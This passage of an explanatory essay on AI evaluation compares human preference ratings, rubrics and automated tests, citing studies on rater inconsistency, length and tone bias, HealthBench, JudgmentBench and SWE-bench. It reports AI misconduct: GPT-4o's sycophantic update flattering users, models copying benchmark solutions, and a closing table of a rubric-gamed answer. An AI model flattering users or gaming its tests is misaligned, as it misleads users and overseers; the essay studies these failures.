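| Real taste | Choice stays | Choice stays | Right |
| Made up on the spot | Choice may change | Choice often changes | Usually right |

Some raters deliberately give unreliable ratings. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor for various AI companies who either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. If honest raters choose the better answer 80% of the time, replacing 5% of them with people who choose at random lowers the share of correct labels to 78.5%. If the replacements are instead as good as honest raters at spotting the better answer but deliberately pick the other one, the share falls to 77%. The contractor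 doubted that their own ratings made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

Differences in taste may explain some of the low agreement in AttuneBench. The two raters who agreed least, at 49%, were a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety and a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis. They may have wanted different things from a comforting reply, though three raters are too few to tell. If they did, a model trained on their combined choices might suit neither.

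Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) address the third cause in *Position*, arguing that preference data often don't reflect genuine preferences. They draw on decades of research in which people answered survey questions they had no opinion about, or changed their answers when the wording changed. In PluriHarms, a dataset of requests that people rated from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

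Sometimes an answer gives people little to base a preference on. In another dataset, PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical answer at least 15 points differently. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. These shares don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers selected the cases for inconsistency. Their explanations are also holistic judgments, based largely on what the answer was about.

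MT-Bench also suggests that some choices aren't firmly held. When raters who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its judgment, they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Some had probably noticed a real mistake, but others may not have felt strongly about their first choice.

Asking raters the same question again won't show whether they interpret the instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, so their disagreement will look like a difference in taste even if clearer instructions would remove it.

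### Should developers remove inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. In their detailed results, the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters differed by 13.19 points out of 100, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points. They report in their summary, however, that the filtering moved mean ratings by more than 13 points, which is the full gap between the two halves.

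The case for filtering out inconsistent raters is that they rated requests as less harmful on average. This pulls the overall average down, and collecting more ratings from the same mix of people wouldn't correct it. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so filtering is less likely to silence one group. But developers therefore need to ask some questions twice to screen for consistency.

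In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate each rater's reliability and give more weight in training to pairs on which raters agree. They report better results than with widely used methods. But favoring consensus can't correct a bias that most raters share, and it may treat an unusual taste as unreliability.

Filtering calls for care because nobody knows the correct harm ratings for PluriHarms, so the higher ratings from consistent people aren't necessarily more accurate. The link between consistency and severity may also be partly an artifact of the scale. Someone who rates every request near 100 leaves little room for their ratings to differ, so they can look more consistent than someone who uses the whole scale, even if the second person distinguishes better between mild and serious harm.

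Removing people who disagree with the others is even riskier, because it raises agreement whether or not they were wrong. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* dropped one of six raters because that person agreed with the others less (0.49) than the others agreed among themselves (0.56). The rater may have been careless, but a rater who was the only one to notice a dangerous drug combination would also show low agreement with the others.

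Developers can also drop the answer pairs that raters disagree on, instead of dropping raters. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs with the largest disagreements, agreement on direct choices (kappa) rose from 0.40 to 0.64. But most of the pairs that looked ambiguous when people chose between answers did not look ambiguous when the same people scored each answer separately. Dropping those pairs would therefore remove difficulties that came partly from the question format.

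Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. Until someone tests this, the safest grounds for removing a rater are mistakes on easy pairs with known answers and frequent changes of preference on identical pairs, rather than disagreement with other raters.

### Length, formatting, tone and agreement with the user

Raters can also be consistently swayed by features that have little to do with quality.

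**Length.** For AlpacaEval, a 2023 benchmark from Stanford, four people judged each of about 650 pairs of answers. One person's choice matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the majority 62.2% of the time, so a rule that ignores what the answers say predicted raters' choices nearly as well as another rater did. This doesn't show whether people liked the length or the extra content. Mark Steyvers and colleagues came closer to separating the two in 2025, when they found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the added length didn't improve accuracy.

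In 2024, the team behind Arena added style to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that it accounted for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists as well as each model's strength. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and even less for headings and bold text. Between two otherwise equal models, an advantage of one standard deviation in length would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while the same advantage in lists would raise it to less than 51%. These are correlations from ordinary votes, so part of the apparent effect of length may come from longer answers being more complete.

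**Assertive tone.** Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo (2023) had models write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked people to mark the errors. People tended to miss more factual errors in the assertive answers. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. This second experiment measured how much people relied on answers, not which ones they preferred, but a rater who trusts a confident mistake will probably also prefer it.

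**Agreement with the user.** In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed 15,000 human preferences, using a model to label features of the answers. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of raters' preferences. With other features held equal, a match made an answer about six percentage points more likely to be preferred. People usually preferred a truthful correction to an answer that endorsed a misconception, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people on advice about personal conflicts. Participants rated sycophantic answers, which took their side, as higher quality and trusted them more. Those answers also left participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

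These findings don't show that people are easily fooled by just any surface feature. Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, including length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. Reward models, which are trained to predict preferences, chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and their choices often differed from people's. In training data, these features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices but 0.36 with those of a strong reward model. A reward model can evidently amplify a weak or occasional human bias, or acquire one that most raters don't have.

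### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

On May 2, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. This is unsurprising, since the rater is the one being flattered. But OpenAI thought that changes to how the model used memory and newer data may also have contributed, so user feedback is a likely cause but perhaps not the only one.

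Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the model in a limited test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were positive. The testers' holistic judgment was better than the measurements here because they noticed something nobody was measuring. As with other broken-leg cases, though, one success doesn't show how often such doubts are right.

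### Raters who use AI

Some preferences recorded as human may come from AI. Cox spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that such projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. All three said that the people who review contractors' work are not allowed to use AI, and two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using it. One admitted to having used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors, confirmed that it forbids using AI and removes anyone it catches doing so.

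The evidence therefore shows that some raters do this, but not how many. One contractor said there were "tons" of cases in a group of thousands, but that is only an impression. Official counts wouldn't establish the number either, because the reviewers' error rate is unknown. Under the rules, reviewers must not use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and must instead judge the overall pattern from signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. They may miss careful cheats and accuse honest people.

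A study by Prolific, however, found little sign of chatbots in online surveys, though it used participants with high approval ratings (Retraction Watch, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026). Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool. People may also be more tempted to use a chatbot when they are paid to rate long answers than when they fill out a short survey.

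If raters paste two answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict, the developer pays for human judgment and gets a model's biases. Raters who use the same chatbot will also make the same mistakes, which makes their labels look more reliable. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two model graders gave the same verdict 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people. An unexpected rise in agreement could therefore be a sign that raters are using a chatbot. Testing a model grader against such labels would also be misleading, since the test would partly measure agreement with another model. Developers could check for chatbot use by collecting a smaller set of judgments under supervision and comparing them with the rest.

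Some contractors may use AI only to write the explanations that accompany their ratings. That would spoil the explanations but leave the preferences human. Cox's reporting doesn't show how common this is, or how common it is to use AI to choose the ratings too.

### When is it a mistake to prefer the longer answer?

Suppose specialists compare 100 pairs of answers and find that the longer one is better in 60. A rater who prefers the longer answer in about 60 pairs isn't necessarily biased. To find out, we need to look at the rater's errors:

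| | Pairs | Rater's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Shorter answer is better | 40 | 15 | 37.5% |

This rater is right in 79 pairs, but most of the errors are choices of a longer, worse answer. If the rater were equally accurate but didn't favor longer answers, the error rate would be about 21% in both rows.

A rater who can't tell which answer is better will be right more often than not by choosing the longer one, as long as longer answers are usually better. This habit becomes harmful when developers train a model on the choices, because the model can learn to write more without adding anything useful, and length then stops being a good sign of quality. Training can also make the model's remaining errors harder to spot.

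A developer without specialists' verdicts can still test whether length sways raters by padding answers with words that add no information. The MT-Bench researchers tested model graders this way, adding a reworded copy of a list to each of 23 answers. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. A similar test on people would be more informative than counting how often they choose the longer answer. Yang and colleagues also examine length in JudgmentBench's legal work.

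For the warfarin question, answer B would be better with a few more sentences listing the signs of bleeding to watch for, and raters should prefer that version. They shouldn't prefer a version that only repeats the same warning in different words, and adding a page about knee exercises would make the answer worse by burying the warning. Arena's adjustment for length treats all three additions alike, so it can take away credit that a thorough answer deserves.

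## Do rubrics judge model answers better than overall preferences?

Studies of model answers have had mixed results on whether rubrics work better than overall preferences. Rubrics have done well in training models, but preferences did much better in the most direct comparison with human experts. In principle, a rubric should leave raters less room to reward length or warmth, because it specifies what to look for. Research on formulas also supports using rubrics, since a simple sum usually combines people's observations better than they do themselves.

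### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, tests models on 5,000 realistic conversations about health. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. As Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the grader decides only whether the answer meets it. The formula is

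score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points

and anything below 0 counts as 0.

Ravichandran and colleagues work for a company that makes a medical assistant. In one of their examples, a clinician asks it about a patient with hemophilia whose blood pressure keeps dropping after a joint bleed:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first sentence or two | +10 | No |
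| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No |

The answer earns −3 of a possible 25 points, so it scores 0. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have earned 17 points and scored 0.68. The rubric counts this omission twice, as 10 points not earned and 10 points lost, so the emergency outweighs everything else.

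Negative points could also fix the methotrexate rubric, which gave 15 of 20 points to an answer with a deadly dosing schedule and 9 to a safer one. Subtracting 10 points for telling the patient to take the drug every day would lower the dangerous answer's score to 5, but the rubric's author would have to foresee that error.

Rubrics don't remove the influence of length either. A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, whether or not a patient would want to read all of it. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, adjusts for response length.

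HealthBench normally uses a model as its grader. OpenAI checked this grader against 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether an answer met one of 34 recurring criteria. The measure of agreement, macro F1, weights "met" and "not met" equally and is 1 for perfect agreement. Physicians chose "met" in 77% of these judgments, so a grader that always chose "met" would score about 0.44. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a score of 0.698 for a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, compared with 0.672 for physicians judged against each other.

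A model grader therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. But graders that agree with physicians about equally well can differ in how generously they score. *MeditronFO* compared its own scores for one of OpenAI's models with the scores OpenAI published. With Gemma as the grader, the scores were 6.9 points higher out of 100 on the full benchmark and 11.6 higher on its hardest part. With Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, they were 16.3 and 27.4 points higher. All the scores used the same rubrics and formula, which determine how points add up but not how readily a grader awards them.

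Some evidence suggests that a model grades better with a rubric than without one. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same formula, with rubrics that a model derived from doctors' replies in online medical communities. They report that scores based on these rubrics matched physicians' judgments much more closely than a model's overall scores did. But the physicians graded answers against the same criteria, which probably favored the rubric.

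### Physicians disagree about single criteria too

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time about whether an answer met a single criterion. Because 77% of the labels were "met", chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is a little under 0.4. That is no better than the figures for overall preferences in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study (0.40) and Lv and colleagues' (0.43), although the tasks were very different.

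These disagreements affect the total score. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments, with a kappa of 0.51. Their total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where 1 is full marks, even though they used the same rubric and calculated the totals in the same way.

Borgohain and Mariathas then attributed 2.4% of the variation in the met-or-not labels to some physicians being stricter than others, 15.8% to some criteria being harder to meet than others, and the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. They interpreted this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgments, but it also includes differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't, because their calculation has no separate term for the quality of the answer.

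The variance within a case is about 0.11 here, since for yes-or-no labels it equals half the chance that two raters disagree. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement between physicians accounts for roughly 60% of the variation in labels. Differences that the physicians agree on account for much of the rest.

Replacing a few strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. Badly written criteria don't seem to be the main problem either, since differences between criteria explain only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

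Missing information makes a clearer difference. Other physicians had already sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases where physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical evidence is unclear | 13.4% |
| Context is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians can apparently agree that the evidence is unclear and judge whether an answer includes that caveat. They have more trouble when each has to imagine the patient. On the warfarin question, one physician might picture a healthy 40-year-old and another a frail man with kidney disease, so they might disagree about whether a warning is strong enough.

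Adding the patient's age and medical history to the question could reduce such disagreement, but some HealthBench conversations leave out details to test whether the model asks for them. The gain would also be modest, because the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Nobody knows how much of the rest comes from physicians' own inconsistency, because no physician judged the same case twice.

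### Training on checklists and rubrics

A rubric can also replace a reward model in training. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 130,000 user requests. For each request, a large model examined answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. A judge model then scored pairs of answers on every item. Short programs helped score items that code can check, such as whether a certain word appears. The answer with the higher weighted average counted as preferred, and the researchers trained a smaller model on these preferences.

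For comparison, they repeated the training with preferences from two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from the same judge without a checklist. All the figures are percentages:

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 79.9 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 78.5 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
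| ArmoRM | 78.3 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 77.8 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 80.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same judge. Training on its scores gave better results on all five benchmarks when it used a checklist. The programs don't explain the whole gain, since the checklist still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them. In one example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and to garbled text in several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

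The comparison with reward models is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. Training with the Skywork reward model worked much better than training with checklists on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. On those two benchmarks, a model grader picks the answer it prefers overall, while the other three benchmarks check whether answers meet stated requirements. Each kind of training did best on the benchmarks that resemble it. The reward models also predicted preferences better on a standard test, where Skywork scored 93% in the safety category and the checklist scored 71%. The researchers also had to add a general requirement to every checklist, because early models had learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

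Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rubrics for medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers of a small model as it trained, and the researchers varied what the grader saw. The table gives the trained models' scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training:

| What the grader used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
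| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so it favors models trained on rubrics. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a fairer test. There, training on rubrics beat training on the grader's unaided scores by up to 7% in relative terms, much less than the 31% Gunjal and colleagues report for HealthBench. They didn't compare rubrics with a reward model trained on human preferences, so their results show only that rubrics beat a model's unaided overall scores.

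In every rubric row of the table, the grader read the rubric and then gave one overall score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues also tried judging each criterion separately and adding up the results with fixed weights, which worked less well overall. Dawes and Meehl would have predicted the opposite. Much of the benefit of a rubric may therefore come from telling the grader what matters, not from replacing its overall judgment with a formula. However, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional did not lower the score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), which fits Dawes's finding that equal weights do well.

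The table also shows that a good reference answer helped about as much as a rubric. Automatic fact checkers use extra information too. Wei and colleagues' Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), which *HalluLens* (2025) describes, splits a long answer into individual facts and has GPT-3.5 check them with Google searches. Its score also accounts for how long an answer people want, so adding true but unwanted facts doesn't help. If such a checker catches more errors than a rater who only reads the answer, the searches may explain as much of the difference as the splitting does.

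Rubrics can be useful even where a program can check the final answer, because a correct answer may rest on faulty reasoning that the program can't detect. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes training that combined automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions. It reports that this worked better than training on either alone.

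### Fifty-one lawyers, two methods

None of these training studies asked people to grade the same work in both ways. In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was instructed to make them excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance.

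For each task, a lawyer read one answer at each level. The lawyer then either scored all three with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The researchers checked how well each method recovered the intended order:

| | Choosing between two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
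| Pairs of levels in the right order after pooling the lawyers | 91% | 57% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlation of 0.908 makes individual lawyers look more accurate than they were, because it pools about 17 choices for each pair of levels. Each lawyer was right only about two times in three. If 17 people are each right 67% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 93% of the time, close to the 91% in the table. Pooling improved the rubric scores much less. Adding raters reduces the noise in rubric scores, but the resulting order still depends on the criteria, and these criteria seem to have barely distinguished the levels.

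The rubrics failed mainly because their criteria rarely distinguished between the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Many criteria apparently tested whether an answer covered a point, and answers at different levels usually all covered it or all missed it. Such a criterion can't give more points to a better argument about the same clause.

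All eight model graders tested also recovered the order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.0% by comparing and 46.5% by scoring. Deductions caused much of GPT-5.4's difficulty with scoring. On average, it gave excellent answers 0.9 more points than intermediate ones but deducted 1.1 more. Without deductions, its pooled scores put excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing deductions made little difference for the human lawyers.

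### How much of the advantage was length?

Claude usually wrote more when told to do excellent work. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers' choices. A rule that needs no legal knowledge would have easily beaten both methods. This is a weakness of the test, because a longer answer is not necessarily better legal work.

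Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but Claude had rewritten the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had previously been shorter. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

Let L be the advantage from being longer and Q the advantage from everything else. If reversing the lengths only turns L from a help into a hindrance, then

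70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. Length thus accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. The estimate of Q is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 13.2 points.

The calculation implies that lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57% of the time if both answers were the same length. This is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, so length may explain most of the gap between the methods for individual judgments. However, the two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and the researchers didn't test whether reversing the lengths would change the rubric scores too.

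L may not all be bias, either. The rewritten answers may have improved when Claude had more room, in which case some lawyers were right to change their minds.

The intended order is uncertain. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check it, the model chose the excellent answer over the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs. They had avoided easier differences so that the choice wouldn't be trivial. Experience doesn't seem to have helped the lawyers. Those with at least 20 years in practice matched the intended order in 55.7% of their choices, compared with 74.3% for those with 4 to 7 years. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or their idea of excellent legal work may have differed from the one in the prompt.

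Finally, the study tested only one rubric for each task, so other rubrics might not do as badly. Its results do show that criteria written and reviewed by experts can fail.

### Comparative judgment in schools

Education researchers have long compared rubrics with comparative judgment, in which markers pick the better essay in each of many pairs. A formula such as Bradley-Terry then uses their choices to place the essays on a scale. The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people are more reliable at comparing two things than at giving one thing an absolute value.

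In their review of this research, Yang and colleagues report that comparative judgment can be more reliable than rubric marking for complex work such as essays. It also takes less mental effort, and its labor costs can compare favorably with those of rubric marking. In a 2020 study of writing by second-language learners, novice and experienced raters made similarly reliable and valid judgments using this method. Comparing work also lets markers consider qualities that are hard to specify in advance, such as creativity and persuasiveness.

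Rubrics can be highly reliable too, and they let a teacher explain a mark. But a marker who likes an essay overall may score it generously on every criterion, which is called a halo effect. The scores then reflect one overall impression rather than several separate judgments.

The school research supports the finding that comparing is quick and reliable, but it can't show which method is more valid. A comparative scale gets much of its reliability from combining many choices about each essay, so developers who collect a single preference for each pair of answers shouldn't expect the same reliability.

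### When the criteria are wrong

A rubric can fail even if everyone applies it perfectly. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models grade reports on security weaknesses in imaginary computer systems. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every criterion. The graders rejected every flawed report, whether the criteria were written by hand or by a model. They passed about 96% of the correct reports using the handwritten criteria, but only about 4% using the model-written ones, because those included requirements that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problem.

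Changing the grader made little difference. Three Claude models passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports with the handwritten criteria, but only 0% to 4% with the model-written criteria. Without a rubric, all three models passed every correct report, but Claude Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a weakness, because it had no instruction to check for completeness.

On another dataset, people had marked whether answers were faithful to their sources. Here the overall verdict held up well against generic checklists:

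| Method | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 81% | 88% |
| 3 criteria | 78% | 93% |
| 6 criteria | 56% | 96% |
| 10 criteria | 41% | 95% |

The grader did about as well with three criteria as with an overall verdict, but with ten it rejected most of the good answers and caught few additional bad ones. One criterion forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supported, and that criterion alone led the grader to reject about half of the faithful answers to questions. Answering a question from several passages usually requires a modest inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

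Requiring an answer to meet every criterion causes part of the trouble. If each of ten criteria wrongly rejects 5% of good answers and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good answers pass, even though no single criterion would look faulty. When the grader instead read the same ten criteria as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful answers. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found that their grader did better when it could weigh the criteria itself.

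A developer who tests a rubric mostly on flawed answers could easily miss that it rejects correct ones. One model-written rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports but rejected 98.6% of flawed ones. If 90% of the reports in a test set were flawed, it would be right 89% of the time. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two rates separately.

### What a rubric leaves to the rater

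A clerk could fill in Burgess's tally, but a rubric for model answers requires the rater to make many small judgments, such as whether a warning is clear enough. The rubric's author also usually has to choose the criteria without outcome data showing which ones predict good answers.

The effect of noisy criterion judgments is easy to calculate. Suppose a physician gets each criterion wrong with probability 0.126, independently of the others. Two such physicians would disagree about 22% of the time, roughly as in HealthBench. If the criteria have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the noise in the score, as a standard deviation, is

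√(0.11 × (w₁² + w₂² + …)) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

With the warfarin rubric's weights of 5, 3 and 1, the noise is about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine criteria worth a point each would halve this to 0.11. But an author who splits up the criteria only to reduce noise will give small matters as much weight as bleeding. Halo effects would also reduce the benefit, because errors that come from the same impression don't cancel out.

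The results conflict partly because a rubric helps most when answers differ in ways its author can name in advance and a grader can check, such as a missing emergency referral or an ignored instruction. It helps less when two answers make the same points but one makes them better. The legal rubrics seem to have had this problem, although the effect of length makes it hard to say how much better the lawyers' own preferences were.

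The choice also depends on what the developer needs. A lawyer can make about two and a half comparisons in the time it takes to score one legal answer with a rubric, and someone has to write the rubric first. But a model grader can then apply it to thousands of answers. A rubric can also show that a model's medical answers repeatedly fail to mention bleeding, which an overall preference can't.

Developers can combine rubrics with overall preferences. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons rather than to produce a score. For the warfarin question, a pharmacist could first check each answer for dangerous errors. Raters could then choose among the safe answers, and preferring the warmer one wouldn't put the patient at risk.

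## What do fixed rules miss, and what happens when models are trained on them?

The clearest evidence of what a fixed rule can miss comes from software, because a project's maintainers can review code that passed the tests and say whether they would accept it.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model's code change counts as correct if it passes the tests that accompanied the human developers' fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, all but 31 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged (accepted into their code). The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change.

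The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human changes. Most of their objections must have been minor, since they rated these changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average. But reviewers who reject a third of work that was good enough to merge will also reject some good work by models. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its work accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

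Acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good work by models as often as good work by people. If they recognized some of the human changes and accepted them for that reason, 68% is too high and the real gap is smaller.

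Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, faults that are hard to write a test for. METR doesn't see the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use. The gap ranged from 18 points for one project to 43 for another. A single maintainer reviewed all the changes for the project with the 43-point gap, so that person's strictness may explain part of it. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the gap may well be different for current models.

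In METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of the results and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one got the main task wrong. The staff estimated that these four would take a person 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time human developers took to do the tasks from scratch. The reviewers worked from a list of five kinds of fault and accepted only work that had none, so the study compares a narrow checklist with a wider one. Much of what the tests missed could have gone into a rubric.

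### Correct work that fails the tests

Tests can also be too strict. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems in the same benchmark, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%). In one, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it.

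METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes to 27 problems that had failed the tests, and found valid work on only one problem. The two findings are compatible because a change can fail a flawed test and also be wrong, and because METR's sample was small.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests require details the task doesn't mention, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

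According to OpenAI, developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. They may have been good tests for that purpose. Using a rubric to train a model changes the rubric's purpose even more drastically.

### Why a good measure can be a bad target

A rubric can rank ordinary answers well because answers that meet its criteria are usually better overall. Someone who can list the signs of internal bleeding probably also knows that people on warfarin shouldn't take ibuprofen. Training can break this connection because it favors whichever of the model's answers score highest, regardless of how they meet the criteria.

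Suppose a developer trains a model with a longer version of the warfarin rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Short, sound answer | Gamed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Refers the user to a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lists signs of bleeding | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Names other treatments for a sore knee | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Is friendly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
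| **Total** | **14** | **8** | **14** |

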